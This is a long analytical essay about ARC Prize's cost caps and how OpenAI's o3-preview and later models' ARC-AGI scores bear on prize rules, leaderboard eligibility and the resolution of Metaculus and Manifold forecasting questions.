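Under ARC Prize's testing policy, "no single semi-private evaluation run can exceed" $10,000. But in the results it published for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, all 12 runs on the semi-private set cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791.

The runs differed in how much reasoning the model did and in the harness, the software that passes the model its task and manages its notes and memory. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, while the Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed.

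| Harness | Cheapest run | Most expensive run | Multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $26,098 | $49,791 | 2.6 to 5.0 |
| Provider Adapter | $17,332 | $23,457 | 1.7 to 2.3 |

In both harnesses, the cheapest run used the highest reasoning setting and the most expensive run had reasoning turned off, probably because a model that plays badly needs more turns, and each turn costs money. The setting's name therefore doesn't show whether a run will fit under the cap.

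The paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts the cost of a full test of a leading model at tens of thousands of dollars. To contain this cost, the organisers stop a model on any level once it has taken five times as many actions as the median person. This rule sets no limit on spending, and the paper makes no exception to the dollar cap.

The testing policy and the Astra announcement don't contain an exemption either. The policy links to the Astra results, so ARC Prize revised it after that test, yet it kept the $10,000 rule without limiting it to the older versions. In the notes to its leaderboard, ARC Prize also still promised to show only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

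Several explanations are possible. ARC Prize may have dropped the cap for ARC-AGI-3 without updating the policy. Or it may have paid less than the published amounts, because it accepts free credits from AI companies and calculates costs at retail prices regardless of who pays. Or a "run" could mean a single game. Even the most expensive test, which averaged $905 a game, would then be under the cap. But that reading is hard to support, because the policy refers to a run of the whole semi-private evaluation.

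Suppose a forecasting question had asked for a verified score of at least 85% on ARC-AGI-3 "within ARC Prize's cost cap". Astra passed 85% in the Provider Adapter harness, but the cheapest run exceeded the published cap by more than $7,000. Someone who compared the run's published cost with the cap would resolve the question NO, while someone who treated publication by ARC Prize as proof that the run complied would resolve it YES. NO is easier to defend because both numbers are public, though the organisers' own conduct supports YES. The question writer could have avoided the dispute by naming a dollar amount.

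### Whether a cap measures efficiency or the date

The case for a cap follows from Chollet's definition of intelligence, because if efficiency is part of what the benchmark measures, a score without a cost is incomplete. Since ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize has published an efficiency figure with every score. It began with cost because that was the easiest measure to compare between people and AI. Removing the cap would also remove the harder part of the problem, if the organisers' view at the end of 2025 was right. They thought that better engineering could close most of the remaining accuracy gap on the grid puzzles, but that closing the efficiency gap still needed new scientific ideas.

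The main objection is that costs fall so quickly that a fixed dollar cap soon stops excluding anything. The record on ARC-AGI-1 supports it:

| System | Reported in | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berman's first system | 2024 | 53.6% | $29 |
| Berman's second system | 2025 | 79.6% | $8.42 |
| Pang's system | 2025 | 77.1% | $2.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 2026 | 84.7% | $0.17 |

The last row comes from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark. Within about two years, the cost per task fell by a factor of 170 while the score rose by 31 points.

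If the cost of a given result falls by a factor of f each year, a run that costs C dollars today will fit under a cap of K dollars after

```
log(C / K) / log(f)   years
```

If costs fall tenfold each year, Astra's cheapest run would drop below $10,000 in about three months and its most expensive in a little over eight months. At that rate, the cap would mainly delay a qualifying run.

However, the objection conflates two kinds of decline in cost. A system can get under the cap without improving if its provider cuts prices or chips become cheaper. But a new model that needs less computation to solve the same puzzles is more efficient, which is what the cap is meant to reward. Much of the recent decline looks like the second kind. Poetiq's system needed about $30 a task to score 54% on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at its "X-High" reasoning setting, scored 52.9% for $1.90 a task, according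 to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. By 25 December 2025, Poetiq had rebuilt its system on that model and reported 75% on the public puzzles for under $8 a task. Poetiq told The Decoder that X-High was probably cheaper than the setting below it because the model reached correct answers sooner.

A dollar cap can't show whether a run cost less because computing got cheaper or because the system needed less of it. Limits on hardware and hours are better for this, because a price cut doesn't change how much computing a P100 can do in an hour. But ARC Prize has raised those limits too, so an 85% in 2025 would have been a different achievement from an 85% in 2024. Neither kind of cap counts training, so a team can move heavy computation from the test into training and appear more efficient than it is.

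Cost data is also often missing. Only ten systems in the survey, covering 12% of the papers, had cost figures, which ranged from $0.0003 to $44 a task. For most published results, a cost condition can be checked only if ARC Prize runs the system itself.

A cap therefore works best for results that ARC Prize has verified, and over a short period, when prices have little time to change. Over several years, whether a system meets a fixed cap such as $10,000 depends more and more on when it was tested.

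With ARC-AGI-3, the organisers added a measure of efficiency that doesn't depend on prices. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a human baseline, and a system that takes twice as many gets a quarter of the credit. But the score doesn't count the computation between actions. At its highest reasoning setting in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The semi-private run at that setting cost an average of $315 a game, about 25 times what the organisers had paid a person to try a game.

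## Judging o3's December 2024 result against the prize rules

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced test results for o3, an unreleased model, in a livestream. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize presented the ARC-AGI-1 scores and said that ARC Prize had verified them. His chart showed a best score of 32% for o1, OpenAI's previous model, and scores of 75.7% and 87.5% for o3, according to software developer Simon Willison's *Live blog* (2024). Two days earlier, the best score on ARC Prize's leaderboard had been 53.6%.

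According to Willison's notes, Kamradt also called this the first time a model had beaten the top human result. That can't be literally right, because the organisers' two testers had come close to a perfect score. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* later claimed only that the model had passed the "nominal human baseline".

### What ARC Prize tested

OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test the model, now known as o3-preview, and chose the two computing levels for the test. The model produced 6 samples for each puzzle at the low setting and 1,024 at the high setting. A sample is one complete attempt, including the model's long reasoning and its answer. The high setting used about 172 times as much computing as the low one, which is almost exactly the ratio of the sample counts, so the extra computing seems to have gone into more attempts rather than longer ones.

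| Setting | Samples per puzzle | Semi-private set (100 puzzles) | Public evaluation set (400 puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 75.7% | 82.8% |
| High | 1,024 | 87.5% | 91.5% |

ARC Prize originally labeled the low-compute setting "high efficiency" and the high-compute setting "low efficiency", which is easy to misread. The model scored lower on the semi-private puzzles than on the public ones at both settings, by 7.1 points at low compute and 4 at high compute. Both gaps are within the ten points that ARC Prize now permits on ARC-AGI-1, and either could be due to chance.

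How much extra samples help depends on how the system picks its final answer, which OpenAI did not disclose. The simplest method is to submit the most common answer. Suppose that on a hard puzzle the model finds the right grid in 5% of its samples and scatters the rest over many different wrong grids. With six samples, the right grid has only a 26% chance of appearing at all. With 1,024, it should appear about 51 times, far more often than any wrong grid. More samples don't help if the model never finds the rule or keeps making the same mistake, which may be why the high setting still failed on an eighth of the test.

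OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on ARC puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI said the training included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. In December, Chollet had given a narrower description: 75% of the public training set, or 300 of its 400 puzzles. If o3-preview had also trained on the public evaluation puzzles, its two public scores would mean little, though its semi-private scores would still be valid. The narrower description is more likely to be correct, because OpenAI's own staff also referred to the public training set.

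Training on those 300 puzzles broke no rule. ARC Prize published them for training, and other teams used many more. The joint MIT and Cornell system improved after training on 400,000 artificial ARC puzzles, as ARC Prize reported that same week. OpenAI's staff described the ARC puzzles as a tiny fraction of o3's training data. But when ARC Prize published the scores, it had not tested a version of o3 trained without the puzzles, so their contribution is unknown.

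### Four estimates of the cost

OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so every published cost is an estimate. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, reports that the low-compute run over the 400 public puzzles cost $6,677, or about $17 each. ARC Prize gave no cost for the high-compute run, only that it used 172 times as much compute. Willison multiplied the low run's cost by 172 to get about $1.15 million for the public set, or nearly $2,900 a puzzle.

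The semi-private puzzles cost slightly more. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) gives $2,012 for the low run over all 100, or $20 each, and about $346,000 for the high run, or $3,460 each. The high run again cost 172 times as much as the low run.

In late March 2025, ARC Prize raised its cost estimate for o3's high setting from $3,000 to about $30,000 a puzzle. *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reported the change on 3 April. The estimate rose because ARC Prize had repriced the same run using the rate for o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive model at the time. In comments that BusinessGhana carried, Knoop called o1-pro a closer comparison because of the amount of computing o3 used during the test. He added that it was still a stand-in, and that o3 would keep its "preview" label on the leaderboard until OpenAI announced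 a price.

*ARC-AGI-2* later put the costs at $200 a puzzle for the low setting and $20,000 for the high one. These figures must be rounded, since they differ by a factor of 100 rather than 172. In December 2025, ARC Prize gave a much lower figure for the high setting, $4,500, in a note that Willison (2025) quoted in *GPT-5.2*. The note did not explain the change.

Whether the low-compute run stayed within the leaderboard's $10,000 cap depends on which cost estimate is used. Where a source gives only the high-compute run's cost, the table shows that figure divided by 172 as the estimate for the low-compute run.

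| Estimate | High setting, per puzzle | Low setting, per puzzle | Low run, 100 puzzles | Low run under $10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $3,460 | $20 | $2,012 | yes |
| March 2025 | $30,000 | $174 (calculated) | $17,400 | no |
| *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) | $20,000 | $200 | $20,000 | no |
| December 2025 | $4,500 | $26 (calculated) | $2,600 | yes |

The low-compute run stays under the cap if the true price was at most about five times what ARC Prize first assumed. The o1-pro price was about ten times the assumed price, which would put the run over the cap.

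The released o3 would have been another possible stand-in for the December model. In May 2025, o1-pro cost 15 times as much as o3 through OpenAI's API (Willison, 2025). At o3's price, the $200 in *ARC-AGI-2* becomes about $13 a puzzle, and the low run costs $1,300. OpenAI cut o3's price by 80% in June (Willison, 2025), which would bring the run below $300. But the released o3 differs from the December model, so its price isn't clearly a better guide than o1-pro's.

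The high run exceeds the cap at every price discussed here. The lowest total, about $26,700 for 100 puzzles, starts from the $20,000 estimate and uses the released o3's price after the June cut.

### The Grand Prize conditions

The 2024 contest set six conditions that matter here:

| Condition | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 85% | no | yes |
| Private evaluation set | no | no |
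| Offline, on Kaggle's machines | no | no |
| One P100 GPU for at most 12 hours | no | no |
| Published code | no | no |
| Entry by 10 November 2024 | no | no |

The contest required 85% on the private evaluation set. o3's high-compute run scored 87.5% on the semi-private set, so strictly speaking it did not meet even the score condition. Some early coverage recognised that the result fell outside the rules but named the wrong set. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* called the model the first to pass the prize threshold, then noted that it had done so "on the public set" and had exceeded the cost limits.

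The two hidden sets appear to be about equally hard. The ARChitects, who won the 2024 contest, scored 53.5% on the private set and 56% on the semi-private one. Icecuber, the 2020 winner, scored about 20% and 17%. These differences are small and in opposite directions, so o3-preview's semi-private score of 87.5% is a reasonable guess for its private score, though chance alone could have put the private score below 85%.

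Neither the private nor the semi-private set was fully protected against leaks. All four major contests from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 private puzzles, and *ARC-AGI-2* estimates that entrants received about 10,000 scores on them over that time. A team could use those scores to gradually adapt its system to puzzles it had never seen. OpenAI had no such feedback from the private set, but the semi-private puzzles had already passed through its servers when ARC Prize tested GPT-4o and the o1 models.

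To enter, OpenAI would have had to upload o3's weights to Kaggle and run the model offline on hardware time worth about $10. By the December 2024 estimates, the low run used about 200 times that amount and the high run about 35,000 times. The lowest cost estimate for the low run, based on the released o3's price after it was cut, is still more than 25 times the contest's allowance.

OpenAI published neither o3's code nor its weights, so the result did not meet the prize's publication rule. ARC Prize had already enforced that rule in 2024 against the contest's top scorer, MindsAI, which reached 55.5% but did not publish its solution. First place went to the ARChitects, who had a lower score.

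OpenAI announced the result 40 days after the 2024 contest closed. It could not have entered the same result in the 2025 contest either, because that contest used ARC-AGI-2.

OpenAI had not entered the contest, and o3-preview failed more than one of the prize conditions. The prize stayed open, as the organisers had promised in June 2024 it would in such a case.

### The leaderboard's looser rules

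The leaderboard had no deadline, and its main limit was the $10,000 cap. When ARC Prize introduced the leaderboard in 2024, the organisers also promised to publish high scores with open-source code that others could run.

ARC Prize wrote in April 2025 that the low run had been eligible for the leaderboard, and that the high run showed what the model could do without the compute limits. On that account, o3-preview's leaderboard score was 75.7%, almost ten points below the 85% threshold. The only semi-private result above the threshold came from the high run, which exceeded the cap.

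Even the low run's eligibility is doubtful. ARC Prize had switched to o1-pro's price a few weeks before that post, and at that price the run exceeded the cap. ARC Prize probably meant that the run was eligible when it took place. The low runs on both sets were estimated at the time to cost $8,689 in total, so the run would have stayed under the cap even if the cap had covered the public puzzles too.

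The open-source condition is harder to apply. Berman's system and the MIT and Cornell system both came with code. ARC Prize had also listed closed models such as GPT-4o, but anyone could pay for access to those and repeat the test. Nobody outside OpenAI could do that with o3-preview, then or later.

The current policy would not settle the matter either. ARC Prize now requires outside submissions to use only models that are publicly and commercially available. It can still test a company's unreleased model, but the 30-day deadline for publishing the result would never have arrived, because OpenAI never released o3-preview. ARC Prize also warns that some older verified results may not meet its current criteria.

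### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released a model called o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it and the smaller o4-mini within about a week. On ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set, o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. Neither setting reached 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

ARC Prize left the high setting off the leaderboard because most requests failed or timed out:

| Model and setting | Puzzles answered | Correct among those answered | Score if the rest count as wrong | Ranked? |
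|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium | 93 of 100 | about 57% | 53% | yes |
| o3, high | 37 of 100 | 82% | about 30% | no |
| o4-mini, high | 29 of 100 | 89% | about 26% | no |

The 37 puzzles that o3 answered at the high setting were not a random sample. Answers that came back early were more often correct, and weaker settings tended to fail on the puzzles that the high setting left unanswered. The true score could have been anywhere from 30%, if o3 had failed all the missing puzzles, to 93%, if it had solved them all. ARC Prize treated the 82% score on the answered puzzles as an upper bound at best and asked people not to report it. The 89% for o4-mini is even more misleading. The model solved only about 26 of the 100 semi-private puzzles, but the figure looks like a score above 85% on the whole set.

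At medium, o3 scored almost 23 points below o3-preview's low setting. Even if it had solved all seven missing puzzles, it would have reached only 60%. OpenAI confirmed that the two were different models and told ARC Prize that the released version did not have the computing available to o3-preview. OpenAI had also tuned the new model for chat and other products, and had not trained it directly on ARC puzzles, although some indirect exposure was likely. Any of these changes could have lowered the score, and ARC Prize's tests can't separate their effects.

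The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* concluded that results from unpublished models call for caution. The December scores were real measurements, but the model that produced them never went on sale. The setting names aren't comparable either, since "low" meant six samples for o3-preview but less reasoning for the released model.

### A real advance or a purchased score

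Chollet had long doubted that language models could handle unfamiliar problems, yet he called o3-preview's result "a genuine breakthrough". He also wrote that the model was not artificial general intelligence, since it still failed some very easy puzzles. He guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning, each a kind of program written in ordinary language, while another model judged which were promising. Such a search could use tens of millions of tokens on one puzzle. The description reminded Willison of a brute-force chess computer.

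Pfister and Jud are much less favourable, concluding from the same description that o3's score came from knowledge and computing power rather than intelligence. Both work at Lab42, which had helped run the 2022 and 2023 contests. They argue that ARC puzzles suit trial and error unusually well because every rule combines operations from a small set, and a solver can check any candidate rule against the demonstration pairs before submitting an answer. Most real problems don't allow such checks; pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine, for example, spoils the drink.

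*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* found that most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles need only one or two reasoning steps, which keeps the number of candidate rules small and makes the puzzles more vulnerable to brute force. But people also test their guesses against the demonstration pairs, so a solver that checks its candidates isn't necessarily using brute force. That depends on how many bad candidates it has to go through, which neither Chollet nor Pfister and Jud could see for o3.

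The scores at the two settings give some indirect evidence. With six samples, o3-preview already scored more than twice as much as o1 at its best setting. It also beat Berman's system by 22 points, although that system wrote up to 500 programs for each puzzle. By the December 2024 estimate, o3-preview also cost less, at $20 a puzzle against $29 for Berman's system. At $200 a puzzle, o3-preview compares less favorably, but Berman's system would have needed a large improvement from the extra money to close the 22-point gap.

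The released o3 also supports the view that something real had changed. It was an ordinary commercial product with no direct training on ARC, yet it roughly matched the score of Berman's specialised system.

The last stretch, from 75.7% to 87.5%, is different, because there the model stayed the same and only the computing increased. If the score rose by equal steps each time the computing doubled, one can estimate where it crossed the threshold:

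```
share of the gain needed for 85%:   (85 − 75.7) / (87.5 − 75.7) ≈ 0.79
computing needed:                   172^0.79 ≈ 58 times the low setting
cost at the first estimate:         58 × $2,012 ≈ $117,000
```

This rough interpolation from two points puts the cost of reaching 85% at almost twelve times the $10,000 cap. A run at the cap would have used about five times as much computing as the low setting and scored about 79%. So the explanation that the score was bought with more computing fits the part that carried o3-preview over 85%, but it fits the jump from o1 poorly.

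By December 2025, crossing the threshold no longer took exceptional spending. That month, ARC Prize verified a score of 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 a puzzle, or $1,164 for the set. ARC Prize described this as a 390-fold gain in efficiency over o3-preview, using its new estimate of $4,500 a puzzle for the older model. *ARC-AGI-2* gives $20,000 a puzzle, which would make the gain about 1,700-fold.

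## Resolving the forecasting questions that o3 affected

On 20 December 2024, o3-preview's scores settled a question with an 85% threshold on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. They left another question with the same threshold on course to resolve NO on Manifold, where people bet play money called mana. The two resolutions are consistent because the questions had different conditions attached to the threshold.

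### The date on Metaculus

The Metaculus question on when an AI would reach 85% on Chollet's corpus resolved to 20 December 2024, the day of OpenAI's livestream. That date is possible only if the high-compute run counted, because o3-preview scored below 85% on both the semi-private and public sets at the low setting. At the high setting, it scored 87.5% on the semi-private set and 91.5% on the public one.

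The question therefore resolved on a run that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars even by the first estimates, used a set other than the private one, and relied on a model that the public could not use. A $10,000 cap alone would have delayed the resolution date by at least eleven months, to November 2025.

20 December 2024 is the right date for when an AI first solved 85% of a hidden set of these puzzles, regardless of cost. It is a poor guide to when such a system became available, because the version of o3 that OpenAI released four months later reached only 53% at its medium setting.

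### The Grand Prize markets

On Manifold, the user who creates a market usually decides how it resolves. Traders buy YES or NO shares. Each winning share pays one mana, so the price of a YES share can be read as a probability.

One early market was on whether anyone would claim the Grand Prize in 2024. Its successor, Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*, links to it as the "2024 version" and requires at least 85% on the private set. Under that condition, o3 could not have changed the answer for 2024, because the contest had already closed with the prize unclaimed, as Chollet and colleagues recorded, and nobody ran o3-preview on the private set.

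The title and the description could still have conflicted. If ARC Prize had run the model on the private set that December and it had scored 86%, the result would have met the description's condition, but nobody would have claimed the prize. A resolver would then have had to decide whether to follow the title or the description.

A third market, Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by an LLM?*, had no such deadline. Its creator said in the comments that it would resolve when the organisers awarded the prize or shut the competition down, so the market did not resolve NO when the prize went unclaimed in 2024. o3-preview was a large language model that scored above 85%, but it had not won the prize, and the market was still open a year later.

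That market had nearly excluded models like o3 for a different reason. Its creator originally required the answer to come from a "single forward pass", meaning one run of computation through the network. A trader asked whether this ruled out chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The creator couldn't word the condition precisely, so they dropped it and confirmed that chain-of-thought was allowed. If the condition had stayed, the market might have resolved NO even if a reasoning model had won the Grand Prize.

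### Greenblatt's market

Ryan Greenblatt, whose GPT-4o system had led the public leaderboard at its launch, created a market with looser conditions. He advertised it in the comments under the Grand Prize market as a version "which allows for closed source LLMs". Traders in Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* could bet on several deadlines, the first of which was 1 January 2025.

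Greenblatt wrote that systems could use commercial models over the internet. He would date a method from when it was first reported, even if ARC Prize could not test it until much later because the model was not yet on sale. He would exclude solutions whose semi-private scores showed heavy overfitting. He would also apply a cost limit "roughly in line" with the leaderboard's $10,000 cap, though he admitted it was unclear how to do this for a private model with no known price.

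Six months later, o3-preview was just such a model. Its two runs on the public set fare as follows under his conditions:

| Condition | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| At least 85% on the public set | no, 82.8% | yes, 91.5% |
| Cost roughly within $10,000 | yes, $6,677 | no, about $1.15 million |
| Not heavily overfit | yes, 7.1 points lower on the semi-private set | yes, 4 points lower |
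| Reported before 1 January 2025 | yes | yes |
| Model available to the public | not required | not required |

One o3 run failed only the $10,000 cost limit, and the other failed only the requirement to score above 85%, so the 2024 answer resolved NO.

At least one trader apparently missed the cost condition. After selling a YES position for 477 mana, they wrote that 83% was "so close" and that they felt the punishment for "trading too fast before reading the fine print". The market's title mentions only 85%, the public set and the leaderboard, while the cost condition was in the description. The news that day included a score of 91.5% on the public set.

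The uncertainty about unpriced models did not matter, because even at the lowest price estimated for the high setting, about $267 a puzzle, the run costs about $107,000 for 400 puzzles. That is more than ten times the cap, which no reasonable reading of "roughly" allows. About three months after the announcement, another trader suggested to Greenblatt that the answer was NO because o3 had been "well above the cost constraints".

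The low-compute run missed 85% by about nine puzzles out of 400. If it had solved them, the resolution would have depended on which cost figure was used. The run would have qualified at the $6,677 that ARC Prize first reported, but failed at $80,000, the total at the $200 a puzzle that ARC Prize later used. Greenblatt's rule about the date of first report suggests using the cost known at that time, but he did not put that in writing.

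A run with somewhat more computing would have been just as awkward. If the public score rose by equal steps with each doubling, the crossing point was here:

```
share of the gain needed for 85%:   (85 − 82.8) / (91.5 − 82.8) ≈ 0.25
computing needed:                   172^0.25 ≈ 3.6 times the low setting
cost at the first estimate:         3.6 × $6,677 ≈ $24,000
```

Scoring 85% would have taken an estimated 22 samples per puzzle instead of 6, at a cost of about $24,000. OpenAI chose to test only 6 and 1,024 samples, so the estimate rests on two points and could easily be off by a factor of two. If OpenAI had made such a run, Greenblatt would have had to decide whether two and a half times the cap was "roughly" within it.

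The market was also ambiguous about which puzzle set counted. Its title refers to the public evaluation set "on ARC-AGI-Pub", but by December the leaderboard's headline scores came from the semi-private set, as ARC Prize had written two days before the o3 announcement. For 2024, the market resolves NO under either reading, since o3-preview's low run scored only 75.7% on the semi-private set.

### The conditions side by side

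The conditions in the Metaculus row below are inferred from the resolution date. The other rows follow the terms of the Manifold markets and, for the Grand Prize, the contest rules.

| Question | Set | Cost rule | Openness rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, date of 85% on Chollet's corpus | public or semi-private accepted | none that excluded the high run | none that excluded an unreleased model | 20 December 2024 |
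| Greenblatt's market, by 1 January 2025 | public | roughly $10,000 a run | none, closed models allowed | NO |
| Grand Prize claimed in 2024 | private | Kaggle's hardware and time limits | offline, code published | condition not met, prize unclaimed |
| Grand Prize claimed by an LLM | private | Kaggle's hardware and time limits | offline, code published | not settled by o3 |

The choice of question could greatly change a forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who had given 20% to "85% by the end of 2024" would score 0.64 under conditions like those on Metaculus and 0.04 under Greenblatt's, even with the same belief about AI and the same model testing it.

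Greenblatt's conditions were looser than the prize's in almost every respect. He had also written in a comment that 85% on the prize track would normally count for his market, unless there was a clear reason to think the result would not carry over. YES should therefore have been at least about as likely in his market as in a Grand Prize market with the same deadline. In October 2025, Manifold showed 82% for Greenblatt's deadline of 1 January 2026 and 12% for the prize on the original dataset by the end of 2025. The 70-point gap is the traders' estimate of how much the remaining prize conditions mattered.

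### The first run over 85% within the cap

After o3, Greenblatt's market stayed open for later deadlines, the next of which was 1 January 2026. In June 2025, traders put the chance of a qualifying run by then at 91%. By October it had fallen to 82%, which makes sense because the deadline was getting closer and no run had qualified.

The best result within the cap had come in September, when Berman reported 79.6% in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*. He called it a new high score, although o3-preview had reached 87.5% nine months earlier. He compared his result with the low run's 75.7%, so he too left out the run that exceeded the cap.

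Two results before the end of the year exceeded 85%. The costs for the 400 public puzzles are calculated assuming the same cost per puzzle, except those for o3-preview, which are the December 2024 estimates for that set.

| System | Reported | Semi-private score | Cost, 100 puzzles | Cost, 400 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, low | 20 December 2024 | 75.7% | $2,012 | $6,677 |
| o3-preview, high | 20 December 2024 | 87.5% | about $346,000 | about $1.15 million |
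| Berman's second system | September 2025 | 79.6% | $842 | $3,368 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview | 18 November 2025 | 87.5% | $4,426 | $17,704 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, X-High | 11 December 2025 | 90.5% | $1,164 | $4,656 |

Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview was the first verified system to score above 85% on the semi-private set for less than $10,000. It matched o3-preview's 87.5% at a little over 1% of the cost first estimated for o3-preview's run. However, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) describes Deep Think's price as unknown, "presumably" $44.26 a puzzle, and *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, in the newsletter The Batch, also calls the figure an estimate. The true price could be more than twice as high and a run on the 100 semi-private puzzles would still fit under the $10,000 cap.

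At the same price per puzzle, a run over the 400 public puzzles, which Greenblatt's title specified, would cost almost $18,000. To stay under the $10,000 cap, it could cost no more than $25 a puzzle. So Deep Think is the first qualifying system if the cap applies to the leaderboard's own run, but it probably doesn't qualify if the cap applies to a run over the public set.

GPT-5.2 Pro's result removes most of the doubt. The model had a public price, and its cost of $11.64 a puzzle is under the cap for either set. It scored 90.5% on the semi-private puzzles and would very likely pass 85% on the public ones too. If the two sets were equally hard, it would have about a 95% chance of doing so after allowing for sampling error, compared with about 75% for Deep Think. Both chances are probably higher, because ARC Prize considers the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles easier.

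At the end of November 2025, The Decoder reported that Poetiq's systems had maxed out ARC-AGI-1, but that the scores applied only to public puzzles. Greenblatt's conditions don't require verification by ARC Prize, so such a report could count from the day it appeared if it gave an exact score and a cost, and if the result passed his overfitting test.

The first run within the cap was Deep Think's on 18 November 2025 if the provisional price counts, or GPT-5.2 Pro's on 11 December if only a published price does. Both runs came before 1 January 2026, so by Greenblatt's terms the question with that deadline should resolve YES, as should those for 2028 and 2030.

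Greenblatt may not be the person who resolves the question. By October 2025, according to a notice on the market's page, Manifold managed and resolved it. Greenblatt wrote in the description, "I will apply a restriction roughly in line...", so anyone else would have to guess how much deviation he would have allowed. The page linked there described ARC-AGI-Pub in 2024 but now gives ARC Prize's testing policy, which keeps the $10,000 cap but requires outside submissions to use only models that anyone can buy. Greenblatt had said that unreleased models were allowed, and his own words should take precedence over the new policy.

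### Resolving by the letter or by the purpose

Some forecasters think a resolver should apply the criteria exactly as written. Others think the criteria approximate the question people wanted answered, and that the resolver should answer that question when the two conflict.

The main argument for resolving a question by its literal wording is that traders bet their mana on that wording. Someone who read the cost condition in Greenblatt's market and sold YES shares to a hasty buyer on 20 December had understood the question better, and a prediction market is supposed to reward that. Resolving YES because o3 was an obvious breakthrough would instead have rewarded people who had read only the title. Discretion is also risky because Manifold lets creators trade in their own markets, so the person resolving a question may have a stake in the outcome.

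On the other side, most people who consult a forecast never trade on it and see only its title and a percentage. Someone who checked Greenblatt's market in June 2025 to learn whether AI could do these puzzles would have seen NO for the first deadline, although a model had solved more than 90% of the public set by then. If forecasts are meant to inform people, a resolution that misleads most of them is a failure, even if it follows the text faithfully.

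But this argument needs an identifiable purpose, and "85% on ARC" has several. One person wants to know whether any machine can solve the puzzles, another whether it can do so at a tolerable price, and a third whether researchers can reproduce the method. Given o3's result, the answer is yes to the first question and no to the other two. Greenblatt's purpose is fairly clear from how he introduced the market. He wanted to drop the prize's ban on closed models, but he chose to keep a cost limit. His purpose and his text both lead to NO, so the case that seems to favour intent over the letter is a conflict between his intent and other people's.

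A Manifold market created after the o3 announcement, *Before 2028, will any AI model achieve the same or greater benchmarks*, was a harder case. It required a model to match o3's announced results on three tests, including 87.5% on ARC's semi-private set, while averaging no more than a million reasoning tokens per question. The creator wrote that o3 had used 5.7 billion tokens per ARC task at the high setting and 33 million at the low one. On those numbers, a model would have to use thousands of times fewer tokens than o3 did at the high setting.

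The numbers were 100 times too high, because they were totals for the whole set. The low run's cost shows this, since $2,012 for 33 million tokens across all 100 puzzles is about $61 per million, close to the $60 that OpenAI then charged for o1's output. Per puzzle, o3-preview used about 57 million tokens at the high setting, spread over 1,024 attempts, and about 330,000 at the low one. An attempt took around 55,000 tokens.

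When the creator realised that the large number came from combining 1,024 attempts, they considered resolving N/A, which on Manifold cancels the trades and returns everyone's mana. They decided on YES instead, because "strictly speaking" the event had happened and anything else would feel unfair to the people holding shares. They then questioned their own reading, because the released o3 had done slightly worse on some tests than the version announced in December, so arguably no model had yet reached the required scores. Under the question's description, the targets would not move if the final o3 turned out better or worse.

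The market's creator relied on the question's literal wording while unsure whether it had been satisfied. At least the ARC condition had clearly been met by the time the market resolved on 27 December 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% two weeks earlier. Willison gives its price as $168 per million output tokens, so $11.64 per puzzle could buy at most about 69,000 output tokens, far below a million.

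The market's purpose would have been a worse guide because it rested on a mistake. The creator wanted to know when a huge reduction in tokens would happen, but much of that reduction had never been needed. Resolving N/A would have been defensible for that reason, but it would also have wiped out the gains of traders who noticed the error and bought YES while others still believed the figure of billions of tokens. If a market's background information is wrong but its condition is still clear and checkable, resolving by the condition is fairer.

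Sometimes a question's text can't be applied as people first understood it. In Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, the creator named the Verified Leaderboard as the authority on scores. ARC Prize then changed its scoring rules, making high scores easier to reach. In April 2026 the creator announced that the new rules would apply, because the data needed to compute scores under the old ones was not public. This was consistent with the market's text, which relied on the leaderboard. But a trader who had bet on a slow climb under the stricter rules lost out, and could fairly say that 50% no longer meant what it did when they placed the bet.

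In these cases, a question's wording should take priority where its writer foresaw the situation and wrote a condition for it, as Greenblatt did with cost. The question's purpose can help settle what the writer left open, such as how to price an unreleased model or whether $24,000 is roughly $10,000. It is a weak reason to set aside a condition that every trader could read before betting.

Forecasters can't choose which view the resolver will take, so they have to include it in their estimate. Let w be the chance that the resolver waives the cost condition, and q the chance that someone reports a fully qualifying run in the time left. The probability of YES is then

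```
w + (1 − w) × q
```

On the evening of 20 December 2024, with eleven days left in Greenblatt's market, a forecaster might have put w at 5% and q at 2%, which gives about 7%. A trader who saw only the headline score would have estimated close to 100%.

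## Resolving a question after ARC-AGI-2 replaced ARC-AGI-1

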